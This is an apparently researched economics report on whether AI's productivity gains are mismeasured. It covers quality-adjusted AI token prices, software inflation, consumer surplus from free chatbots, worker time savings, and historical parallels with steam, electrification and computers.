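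Syverson's last test compared total income with total spending, which should be equal because every dollar spent is somebody's income. If companies were paying staff to make things they gave away, the wages would count as income but the products would add nothing to spending. Income did exceed spending, but the gap had opened before the slowdown, and the extra income was profit rather than wages.

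Together these studies make a strong case against the mismeasurement explanation for that period. They do not rule it out for AI, whose quality may be changing faster than anything in their data. To apply the explanation to AI, an optimist would have to show that the error has grown since AI spread, and that the products it affects are a large enough share of output to change the productivity figures noticeably.

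### A model that costs the same and does more

AI developers sell access to their models by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. A new model often appears at about the price of the one it surpasses, so a matched-model index records almost no price change. To measure how much such an index misses, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for text and coding models in *The Price of Intelligence*. He placed the models on a single scale of capability, estimated from 4,605 scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do. His regression has the same form as the one for laptops, with capability as the only feature.

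From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model indexes fell by 7 percent a year. The hedonic index fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. All of the hedonic index's decline came from the greater capability of the models on sale, since their average posted price rose slightly over those months. The index fell in steps, as models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the market, and did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

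A fall of 40 percent a year is fast, but Altman's tenfold fall is 90 percent. Most estimates as high as his track the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, and they vary greatly with the score chosen. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate in which the yearly fall was 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and about threefold on another. A deflator has to cover everything people buy, including the newest and most expensive models. But even when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above the January 2025 median of capability, the price fell by 37 percent a year. For 56 models on one marketplace that published usage data for 2025, however, the hedonic index fell by 86 percent, or by 95 percent when weighted by usage. A tenfold fall may therefore describe some customers' experience in some years, but it is a poor summary of the whole market.

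Benchmarks are also an unreliable basis for a price index. If test questions leak into a model's training data, its score rises without the model becoming more useful. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones in Zhu's scale showed signs of this. Dropping the six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but it reduced the estimated fall in price from 40 to 29 percent a year, and from 59 to 32 percent under another statistical treatment. A price index has to measure how much better one model is than another, which even a reliable ranking does not show. The finding is a reason for caution about proposals such as Brookings' *Counting AI*, which suggests that agencies experiment with using benchmark scores to adjust software prices.

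Customers want finished work rather than tokens. If a new model's tokens are half the price but a job takes three times as many, the job costs 50 percent more. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen, although the figures for tokens per task came from a single measurement in mid-2026. Luke Emberson and David Roodman, using a different method and a longer period, estimated that it has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's data include too few of the models they studied to test that estimate.

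The choice of price index can affect estimates of real output growth more than the spending figures do. According to *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper, American spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year. Deflating the same spending by Zhu's hedonic index would give output growth of about 300 percent a year, and the matched-model index would give about 160 percent. The comparison is rough because the working paper includes the training of models, while Zhu covers only their use.

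### A subscription that costs more and includes AI

Consumer software prices have risen recently after falling by about 5 percent a year for a quarter of a century. O'Trakoun (2026) reports in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* that they were 14.5 percent higher in May 2026 than a year before, the largest increase since the series began in 1977. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) suggest that the rise may partly reflect new AI features. They judge that the rise, together with higher prices for data-centre equipment, was large enough to push up headline inflation.

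Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft raised the monthly price of its personal Office subscription by 30 percent in January 2025, and Intuit raised the price of QuickBooks by 45 percent that August. Price statistics treated such increases as pure inflation. That is correct for a customer who only types letters, but one who has the software summarise long reports every day may be getting a bargain. Statisticians can use the price gap between versions with and without AI to estimate roughly what the new features are worth, but only if the company still sells both.

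Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) also point out in *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation*, a more detailed Federal Reserve note from May, that a flat monthly fee covers any number of AI queries, though each one uses computing time that the company must pay for. If customers use the AI more and the company raises its fee to cover the cost, part of the increase pays for more queries. The official index makes no quality adjustment for software, so it cannot separate any of these effects.

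Barbarino and colleagues examined the four months to March 2026, when the official price of "computer software and accessories" rose by about 20 percent, an annual rate of 73 percent. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, deflates this spending with a consumer price index that includes flash drives and blank discs, although its own category contains neither. Data centres had been buying up memory chips, and the price of flash drives had risen by 69 percent. Barbarino and colleagues subtract the contribution of these accessories and arrive at 52 percent. That correction looks too large, because a category without accessories ought to use the price of software alone, which by their own estimate rose at an annual rate of 74 percent.

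Quality makes a much bigger difference. They compared successive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 117 benchmark results and found an average improvement of 39.4 percent over roughly the same four months. They then assumed that some fraction of this made consumer software better. Applied to software alone, their method gives these results:

| Share of the benchmark gain counted as better software | Change in software prices, annual rate |
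|---|---|
| None | up 74 percent |
| A quarter | up 31 percent |
| Half | up 2 percent |
| All | down 36 percent |

There are no data to determine which row is right. Barbarino and colleagues regard the full gain as a likely upper limit, and it surely is, since a model that does better on law and mathematics tests may be no better at writing a birthday invitation. Counting a quarter of the gain would lower measured annualized inflation outside food and energy by about 0.3 percentage points and raise real consumer spending by a similar amount. That would add noticeably to growth if it lasted, but these four months were exceptional.

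### What the national accounts cannot yet show

An error in measuring the price of AI does not always affect measured national growth. If the AI service used by the insurance firm described earlier becomes twice as good for the same fee and statisticians miss the improvement, they understate both what the AI company produces and what the insurer uses. The AI company then looks less productive than it is and the insurer more productive, and the two errors cancel in the national total. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) notes that businesses buy almost all direct access to AI models, and that the accounts treat most of those payments as running costs. For this part of the market, measured national growth depends less on the price index for AI than on the indexes for insurance, legal advice and everything else that firms make with it.

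The errors do not cancel for AI that households buy, for exports, or for software that counts as investment. Software that a company writes for its own use is especially hard to measure. Nobody sells it, so statisticians generally value it at its production cost. If a bank's programmers use AI to write twice as much good software for the same wages, recorded investment stays the same, and the statistics miss the gain unless the deflator falls. Because AI now writes a great deal of software, this may be one of the larger gaps in the statistics.

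BEA economists Highfill and Samuels (2026) acknowledge in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* that the accounts have no line for AI. To create one, they write, statisticians would have to identify which businesses produce AI, measure the use of AI that comes free or bundled with other products, track inputs such as data centres, and construct prices for AI services of constant quality. Errors in any of these steps end up in industry TFP, which is calculated as a residual. Even basic data on AI use are uncertain, since nearly a quarter of companies in the Census Bureau's survey for 2022 did not know whether they used it.

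In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (2026), the same economists, Highfill and Samuels, examined whether AI was already making other things cheaper. They compared the quarter of industries that used AI most with the rest. Relative to prices in the other industries, prices in the heavy-use industries grew about 2 percent a year more slowly in 2022 and 2023 than they otherwise would have. The economists do not claim that AI was the cause, and there are good reasons for caution. Only about one company in twenty reported using AI in those years. The heavy users were mostly in fields such as information and professional services, while the other industries included farming and mining, whose prices respond to different shocks.

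Highfill and Samuels credit three improvements in statistics, along with more data and a real acceleration in the industry, for the eventual agreement that computers had raised growth. BEA adopted a formula in 1996 that reflects shifts in what people buy, and in 1999 it began to count software as investment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics extended hedonic pricing for information technology in the same period. In June 2026, BEA's director promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year (Arora, 2026).

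## Free services and saved time that output figures miss

Better price indexes would help statisticians measure what people buy, but they can't correct the price of a free chatbot. Its answers add nothing to GDP when users pay nothing for them, however many they get. Optimists can therefore argue that AI benefits people in ways no productivity figure shows, through free services at home and easier days at work, and economists have tried to measure both.

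### Why a free chatbot hardly counts

GDP does include much of the economic activity around chatbots. Data centres count as investment, and Carollo and colleagues report that spending on them has climbed sharply. Subscriptions count too, but few people have one. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) examined the card payments of 174 million American consumers and found that about 2.9 percent were paying at least one of four major AI providers in April 2026. Nearly all of these subscribers paid $30 a month or less. If a company sells advertising next to its free answers, national accountants treat the advertising as a running cost of the advertiser, not as something the user consumes.

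A free service can reduce GDP. Someone who pays $60 to have a family letter translated adds $60 to GDP. If a chatbot translates the next letter for free, GDP loses that $60, although the customer has both the translation and the money. She will probably spend the money on something else, which returns GDP to its earlier level but still leaves the free translation uncounted.

Economists call the value that goes missing here consumer surplus, which is the most a person would pay for something minus what they do pay. Suppose three people use the same free chatbot, and the company then starts to charge $20 a month for it:

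| | Most they would pay | Surplus when it is free | Surplus at $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance translator | $100 | $100 | $80 |
| Student | $12 | $12 | None; gives it up |
| Pensioner | $2 | $2 | None; gives it up |
| Total | $114 | $114 | $80 |

The new price adds $20 a month to GDP and leaves the three users a combined $34 worse off. The company gains $20 of that, and the other $14 is lost. The table also shows that an average can be a poor guide to what a typical user gains, since the free version gives its users $38 of surplus on average but two of the three get $12 or less.

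### Paying people to give something up

Economists can estimate the consumer surplus from a priced good by measuring how sales change with its price, but free services have no price changes to study. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) asked how much money people would need to go without such services. They made each participant a single offer of between $1 and $1,000 to give up Facebook for a month. The share of people who refuse at each price forms a demand curve, and the area under the curve gives the surplus.

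To make people take the choice seriously, the researchers promised to carry out one in 200 decisions. They checked remotely whether the selected people had logged in to Facebook, and paid only those who had stayed off it. The median user wanted $48 a month in 2016 and $38 in 2017, a fall that could easily be due to chance. In a similar laboratory experiment with students in the Netherlands, the median amount wanted was €536 a month for WhatsApp, €97 for Facebook, €59 for digital maps and nothing for Twitter, which most of the students did not use.

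For a wider range of services they asked hypothetical questions, with no money at stake, and collected nearly 65,000 answers. They also had people rank the loss of various things for a year against cuts in income. The two methods gave very different values:

| Loss for one year | Median payment people said they would need, 2017 | Cuts in yearly income that ranked just below and above it |
|---|---|---|
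| All search engines | $17,530 | $500 and $1,000 |
| All email | $8,414 | $500 and $1,000 |
| Online maps | $3,648 | $10 and $100 |
| Video streaming | $1,173 | $10 and $100 |
| Online shopping | $842 | $100 and $500 |

People ranked the loss of the entire internet between cuts of $1,000 and $5,000, far below the $17,530 they wanted to give up search engines alone. Marginal Revolution's *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018) calls the search figure "hard to believe". Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers reply that the ranking comes closer to measuring what people would pay, which is usually less than what they would accept because income limits what they can pay but not what they can ask for. They also point out that the two methods put the services in much the same order. This is good evidence that people value search more than music streaming, but it doesn't help decide how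 many dollars to add to a country's output.

Adding those dollars is the purpose of GDP-B, in which the B stands for benefits. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2019), in *GDP-B*, describe several versions. The simplest adds the value of free services to GDP before calculating growth:

1 + growth of GDP-B = (GDP now + free services now) ÷ (GDP then + free services then) ÷ (1 + inflation)

Facebook did not exist in 2003, so its value then was zero. In 2017 it had 202 million American users. Across two years of experiments, the median payment users needed to go without it was $42.17 a month, which comes to $102 billion a year for all of them. Including that sum raises growth over the 14 years from 28.8 to 29.5 percent, or by about 0.05 percentage points a year. A more elaborate calculation, which uses Hicks's idea of the price at which nobody would want the product, gives 0.11 points a year.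 The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *A new measurement for the value of free goods* (2025) also gives an estimate of about 0.63 points a year for better smartphones.

### Estimates for AI

In a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson estimate that Americans gained about $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. They multiplied 82 million users by an average of $98 a month for 12 months. The main providers' American revenue from generative AI that year was roughly $7 billion.

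The $98 probably belongs to 2025. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) gives the same average for July 2025 and mentions a small December 2024 survey in which the median was only 52 cents. The total for 2024 may therefore be too high. The group's later surveys asked users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum between $1 and $500. The newest total comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page by the same research group.

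| | Average value per user, a month | American users | Surplus, a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $98 | 82 million | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | 99 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | 115 million | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | Slightly less than in March | More than in March | $183 billion |

*Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), a post on the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, calculates that $97 billion was about 0.33 percent of American GDP in 2024. It was about 0.5 percent of household consumption. By mid-2026 GDP was running at roughly $32 trillion a year and consumption at roughly $22 trillion, so $183 billion was a little under 0.6 percent of GDP and about 0.8 percent of consumption. The increase over the year to July 2026 was $67 billion, or about 0.2 percent of GDP. Adding it to measured growth would be a noticeable correction, but a small one compared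 with the 2.2 percent growth in output per hour in 2025.

Most users said they would give up AI for much less than the average of $124.50 a month. The median user in March 2026 wanted about $11 a month, up from about $3 the previous summer. In data that Collis presented on slides, 44 percent of users would have given up AI tools for $1. But 12 percent of the people who were offered $500 in March 2026 turned it down. Even if each of them valued AI at exactly $500, they would account for about $60 of the $124.50 average. If all 115 million users had the median valuation, the total would be about $16 billion a year instead of $172 billion. The $172 billion figure is the right total because heavy users' gains are real, but it depends on a small group whose answers are the hardest to check.

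### How far to trust them

Nobody in the AI surveys had to give anything up, so respondents lost nothing by refusing. They also take online surveys for money, and a quarter of them had a paid AI subscription. If they were typical of American users, about 14 percent of working-age adults would have one. Egan and colleagues' card data show 2.9 percent of consumers paying. Employers' subscriptions, which count in the survey but not in the card data, may explain much of the gap, but the sample may also be unusually keen on AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that any bias probably affects each survey alike, which makes the change between surveys more reliable than the level. That seems fair for surveys a few months apart.

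A person can value AI highly and still have no reason to pay for it when good free versions are available, so the low number of subscribers does not show that the surplus is imaginary. But it means the high valuations have very rarely been tested with real money.

Other people's choices affect the answers too. The Dutch students wanted a median of €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month because everyone they knew was on it. If they had all moved to another service together, each would have lost much less. Applying that median to 10 million Dutch users would make WhatsApp alone worth an extra 4.1 percentage points of growth a year, which is absurd, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer the calculation only as a rough guide based on an unrepresentative sample. They argue that a network is a real benefit, as it was for the telephone, but accept that the calculation should account for substitutes.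 A chatbot's value depends less on who else uses it. Still, a student may refuse $200 to give up AI mainly because her classmates would keep using it, and that part of her valuation would disappear if the whole class gave it up.

Habit also raises the value people place on free services. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections. Those who left reported being slightly happier, and afterwards they wanted less money to leave again. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their AI estimate leaves out digital addiction, loss of expertise and other harms, along with wider benefits such as faster scientific discovery. GDP has the same fault, since it counts cigarettes at full price without subtracting the harm they do. Surplus is therefore defensible as a companion to GDP, but not as a measure of whether people are better off.

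Adding the value users place on AI to GDP also counts some of that value twice. Nearly half of the users surveyed in March 2026 used AI for work, and they valued it more highly than the others did. If a freelancer refuses $500 to give up AI because it brings her $600 of extra business, the $600 is already in GDP.

The most important objection for abundance is that people can't pay rent with consumer surplus. A tenant who values a chatbot at $124.50 a month has no more money for the landlord. Free services do save people money when they replace something people used to buy, as with the translated letter. They also seem to benefit rich and poor about equally, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only a weak link between income and valuation. But people can save only what they were already spending on things a chatbot can do, and a low-paid renter probably spent little on services such as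 translation.

### Clean water and antibiotics

Uncounted surplus is much older than the internet. A patient with pneumonia would give almost everything she owns for a course of antibiotics that may cost a few dollars, and GDP includes only those few dollars. Piped water is also worth far more to people than they pay for it. In the 2019 ranking, people considered a year without toilets at home worse than losing $20,000 of income or going a year without the internet.

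Sex, Drugs and Economics objects that GDP-B adds the surplus from a few fashionable goods, when every good produces some. This makes growth look faster without showing how much faster it really was, and the surplus from other goods may be shrinking at the same time. For example, a user who now asks a chatbot what she used to ask a search engine would want less money to give up search, and that loss should be counted too.

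Defenders of the measure can answer that growth depends only on changes. Americans had toilets and antibiotics in both 2025 and 2026, so the surplus from them cancels out, while the surplus from AI grew. This answer works for judging whether AI made people better off over that year, but not for comparing AI with earlier technologies. Official growth figures for the 1940s leave out most of what penicillin was worth, so a fair comparison has to add surplus to growth in both the 1940s and the 2020s.

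AI does not yet stand out even when compared with Facebook, another free service. The median Facebook user in 2016–17 wanted $42 a month to give up the service, with real payments at stake, while the median AI user in March 2026 wanted about $11 to give up AI. The samples and methods differ, and AI use is still spreading, but the comparison weighs against the view that free chatbots have already transformed ordinary life. The Stanford researchers have begun asking about everyday products alongside AI, which should eventually allow fairer comparisons.

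### Time saved at work

Workers can also benefit from AI without producing more. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), Donghyun Suh and Samil Oh, economists at the Bank of Korea, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. They found that 51.8 percent had used generative AI for their jobs at some point, and 37.4 percent had done so in the previous week. AI had cut the working time of those who used it that week by an average of 3.8 percent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The average saving across all workers, including those who did not use AI, was 1.4 percent, or about half an hour.

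Suh and Oh built these figures from individual tasks. Workers chose their main tasks from a list for their occupation and said how AI had changed the weekly hours each one took. To measure output, the economists asked workers to rate their current volume of work against a pre-AI level of 100. They also asked how long people spent at work and how much of that time they were actually working, excluding breaks and idle time. Suh and Oh call the difference on-the-job leisure.

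About half of the users saved little or no time, while a few saved more than 20 percent. Data analysis and problem-solving became 11.8 percent quicker, but handling customer complaints was among the few tasks that tended to take longer. Time saved was almost unrelated to change in output, with a correlation of 0.008. The share of time at work spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. Workers who saved more time reported a bigger improvement in job satisfaction, even when their output had changed by the same amount.

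Suh and Oh conclude that workers take the gains from AI mainly as leisure, but the near-zero correlation between time saved and extra output is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If some workers use AI to do the same job faster and others use it to do more in the same time, the two measures will not be correlated even when AI is raising total output. The leisure figure also looks too small to account for all the time saved. If people had stayed at work as long as before, a 3.8 percent cut in active work should have raised the leisure share by about three points, not 1.3. Some may have gone home earlier, or the answers may be inconsistent. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, which suggests that they either had early trouble using AI or found the question hard to answer.

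The study does show why hours saved don't translate directly into productivity. Suppose an analyst writes 100 reports in 40 hours, and AI then saves her an hour and a half of that time. If she spends it on more reports, she writes about 104, and her output per hour rises by 4 percent. If she spends it chatting with colleagues, she still writes 100 reports, and her measured productivity stays the same because official hours include slack time at work.

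CCIA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report from a technology trade association, finds that 47 percent of US workers use generative AI on the job and save about six hours a week, and it converts that time into a productivity gain of roughly 16 percent. American workers in 2026 may well save more time than Koreans did in mid-2025, since the tools have improved so much. But if 47 percent of workers had really produced 16 percent more, and were otherwise typical, national output would be about 7.5 percent higher, equal to more than three years of productivity growth at the 2025 pace.

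An easier working day is still a gain in welfare that GDP misses. It is probably worth less to the analyst than an extra hour and a half at home, because she cannot spend the time with her children or on a second job. She may also lose it once her manager learns that 100 reports take 38 and a half hours, since he can then ask for 104 in a 40-hour week.

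## Why earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity

Steam engines, electric motors and computers all spread for decades before they raised national productivity by much. Optimists often cite this record to explain why AI's gains so far look ordinary. Daly (2026), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, said in a talk, *The AI Moment?*, that "transformations take time." The argument is worth testing because historians know in some detail what people did during the earlier delays.

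Economists call inventions of this kind general-purpose technologies. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) identify three features of these technologies: many industries adopt them, they keep improving, and they lead people to invent other things. They contrast them with the light bulb, which made nearly all indoor work easier but raised productivity little further once every workplace had one. An invention that raises output per hour by 5 percent over 20 years adds about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth during that period and nothing afterwards. A general-purpose technology can keep growth higher for longer because each improvement or related invention raises output per hour again.

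### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) uses growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to British labour productivity over the next 140 years.

| Percentage points a year | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
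| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Each figure combines the effect of more steam equipment per worker with the effect of cheaper steam power or transport. For stationary engines, Crafts calculated the effect of cheaper power from the money it saved users. In 1900 prices, a steam horsepower cost a textile mill about £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. Britain used 9.7 million steam horsepower in 1910, so the saving was about £38 million, or 1.8 percent of GDP. Over 40 years, that comes to only 0.05 percentage points a year.

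Steam was slow to raise productivity because it remained expensive for a long time. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire mill £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and many mill owners could already use a river for power. Steam did not catch up with water power until 1830, when each supplied 160,000 horsepower and steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital. The cost then fell to £13.4 in 1850 and £8.0 in 1870, as better boilers made high-pressure engines practical. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

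Crafts at first put the delay at about 80 years. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), dates the peak of steam's contribution to productivity growth to about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Neither version includes indirect benefits, such as those factories gained by clustering in cities once they no longer needed a river. Crafts thinks these also came mainly after 1850, so including them would make steam's effect larger but no earlier. At its peak, steam accounted for roughly a third of the growth in British labour productivity, which is a lot for one technology but far from enough to transform the whole economy.

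### Electricity

A nineteenth-century factory usually had one large steam engine or water wheel, which turned long iron or steel shafts under the ceiling. The shafts drove the machines through belts and pulleys (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room, and if the engine broke, work could stop in the whole factory.

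American manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. Many early buyers replaced the engine with a motor but kept the shafts and belts. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but the work inside changed little. Later, engineers divided the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor, and eventually gave every machine a motor.

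Once each machine had its own motor, a factory no longer needed shafts, heavy walls to hold them up, or several floors to keep machines close to the engine. Owners could build on one storey and arrange the machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved through the plant without doubling back. They could also alter one department without stopping the others. The economic historian Paul David made this story famous in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator), in which he argued that workplaces might need to be rebuilt in a similar way for computers.

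The rebuilding took about 40 years. Electricity supplied under half a percent of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the 1880s, about 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904, according to David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that the share passed 50 percent around 1919 and reached nearly 80 percent in 1929. Owners waited because their old factories still worked, so tearing them down would have lost money, and because electricity from large power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave them a reason to build new plants.

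The gains were large when they came. The figures Devine reproduces imply that American manufacturers produced 64 percent more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5 percent fewer hours of work and only 8 percent more capital. Output per hour rose by 72 percent in those ten years, after rising by 12 percent in the previous ten. TFP in manufacturing, which had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s. David and Wright found that growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so a few exceptional products such as cars cannot explain the acceleration.

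Changes in the labor market also contributed to the surge. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 hourly wages in industry, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright argue that this change and the new factories reinforced each other, since a plant in which materials flow continuously needs reliable workers. Their explanation is convincing, but it makes electricity a less exact precedent. If immigration had continued, the surge might have been smaller or come later, so this one case can't establish a standard 40-year delay.

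### Computers

In a July 1987 book review cited in Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The puzzle became known as the Solow paradox. American output per hour grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.2 percent a year from 1979 to 1997, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*. The slowdown had begun before most offices had a computer, so the question was mainly why computers had not ended it.

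David sorted economists' answers into three kinds. Some blamed faulty statistics, though later studies of prices largely ruled that out for the slowdown after 2004. Others thought people had oversold computers. David himself argued that the transition took a long time.

One reason is that a technology can be widespread and still make up a small part of the economy. David cites estimates by the economist Daniel Sichel that the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 percent a year from 1987 to 1993 and the stock of software by about 15 percent. But income from hardware was only about 0.9 percent of national income and income from software about 0.7 percent, so together they added about 0.26 percentage points a year to output growth.

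David also thought that companies had used computers in the wrong way. In the 1970s they could buy word-processing machines designed for particular jobs, such as producing contracts or insurance forms. Personal computers replaced these machines in the 1980s because they could do many other jobs too, and office workers then spent time on layouts, backups and upgrades. Business letters looked better but did not necessarily take less work. David admitted that nobody had the figures to judge whether the change had been a mistake, so this part of the explanation is plausible but unproven.

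Productivity growth finally picked up in the mid-1990s. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then at the Federal Reserve, divided growth in output per hour among its sources, and Crafts gives their results for the American nonfarm business sector. In these results, information technology includes computers, software and telecommunications equipment.

| Percentage points a year | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
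|---|---|---|---|
| More information technology per hour worked | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| More of other kinds of capital per hour worked | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| TFP in making information technology | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Other TFP, including a more skilled workforce | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Growth of output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

Growth rose by 0.89 points between the last two periods, and information technology accounts for all of the increase. If companies had learned to organise their work around computers, other TFP should have risen too, but it fell slightly. The surge of the late 1990s came from making computers more efficiently and buying many more of them, which is not quite what happened in the electrified factories.

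The reorganisation may have come a little later. Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh found in a 2008 paper that information technology accounted for about three-fifths of American growth in output per hour from 1995 to 2000, but less than two-fifths from 2000 to 2006. Growth stayed high in the second period because total factor productivity (TFP) and investment outside information technology contributed more. This fits the idea that computer users eventually benefited, although heavy cost-cutting by companies after the dot-com crash may also have contributed.

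Growth in American output per hour fell by more than half after 2004, and Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, counts slowdowns in 27 of 32 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In Australia, productivity growth fell from 2.2 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.2 percent in 2005–21. The surge came after a long wait, as the optimists say, but lasted only about a decade, so the history of computers supports only part of their case.

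Crafts interprets the same numbers differently, suggesting that the real paradox is why people had expected so much from information technology. Even in 1974–90, when Solow saw no sign of computers in the productivity statistics, information technology was adding 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth, much more than steam's 0.38 at its peak. Quality-adjusted price indexes favor computers in this comparison, but Crafts roughly estimates that they add at most about 0.2 points.

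### The productivity J-curve

Statisticians counted the new factory buildings of the 1920s as investment. Much of what a company builds when it adopts computers or AI is harder to see, such as trained staff, new procedures and well-organised data. Economists call these assets intangible capital. Official investment figures leave out most training and reorganisation. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, showed how this omission makes measured productivity first too low and later too high.

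A hypothetical company has 100 employees, who each make $100,000 of goods a year. In the second year, five of them stop making goods to work out how to use a new computer system, and in the third year, ten do. Everyone goes back to making goods in the fourth year. For every dollar of goods the company gives up this way, it can make 20 cents more a year from then on.

| Year | Employees redesigning the work | Goods made | Uncounted investment | Measured TFP growth |
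|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $10.00 million | None | – |
| 2 | 5 | $9.50 million | $0.50 million | −5.0 percent |
| 3 | 10 | $9.09 million | $1.01 million | −4.3 percent |
| 4 | 0 | $10.30 million | None | +13.3 percent |

Hours and ordinary capital stay the same throughout, so measured TFP follows the quantity of goods. It falls by 9 percent over two years and then jumps. If statisticians counted the redesign as investment, total output would be $10 million in each of the first two years, then $10.1 million and $10.3 million. The increase would be the return on the capital that the employees had built, so true TFP would not have changed. Measured TFP goes from 9 percent too low to 3 percent too high, a path that looks roughly like a J on a graph.

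For a whole economy with constant ordinary capital, a simplified version of the equation is:

measured TFP growth ≈ true TFP growth − (*I* ÷ *Y*) × growth of *I* + *s* × growth of *N*

*Y* is measured output, *I* is uncounted investment, *N* is the stock of uncounted capital that this investment builds, and *s* is what that capital earns as a share of output. The minus term is the output that people stop making when they put more effort into intangibles. The plus term is the output that the intangibles later produce, which appears to have no source because the capital is uncounted.

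Suppose that uncounted investment is 5 percent of output and grows by 20 percent a year, while the stock built up by past investment earns 2 percent of output and grows by 15 percent a year. Measured TFP growth is too low by 1.0 − 0.3, or 0.7 points. Years later, investment is still 5 percent of output but grows by only 2 percent a year, while the stock earns 8 percent of output and grows by 5 percent a year. Measured growth is now too high by 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.3 points. The understatement depends on investment growing quickly, so a large but steady amount of training would not keep measured growth too low for long.

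When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted American data for intangibles related to computer hardware and software, TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure. They inferred the value of these intangibles from share prices. If investors value a company with an extra dollar of software at several dollars more, the difference may be the training and reorganisation that came with the software. It may also reflect market power or investors' over-optimism, so the estimate depends on how sound their judgement is.

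Even at face value, 15.9 percent is too small to explain the slowdown after 2004. If output per hour had kept growing 1.5 points a year faster until 2017, it would have ended up about 21 percent higher. The comparison is rough, since the 15.9 percent is for TFP and the 21 percent is for output per hour. But part of the 15.9 percent must have built up before 2004, which leaves even less to explain the slowdown.

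The J-curve differs from the delay in electrification, though the two are sometimes treated as the same. Most factory owners in 1900 had not yet rebuilt their factories, so there were few gains to measure. On the J-curve, companies are already building something valuable, but the statistics don't count it. The difference hardly matters to households at first, because they benefit from hidden capital, such as a reorganised office or staff training, only when it starts to produce things they want.

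### Were the great gains a one-off?

The argument from delay assumes that a large gain is coming. The economist Robert Gordon doubts that any new technology will match the old ones. In his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, he argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 was exceptional because so many basic changes happened together and could happen only once. Homes gained running water, toilets, electric light and central heating. People who had travelled at the speed of a horse could cross a continent by air in a few hours. According to the summary of his view in *Why isn't digitalisation improving productivity growth* (2023), smartphones and social media do not compare with these changes in economic value.

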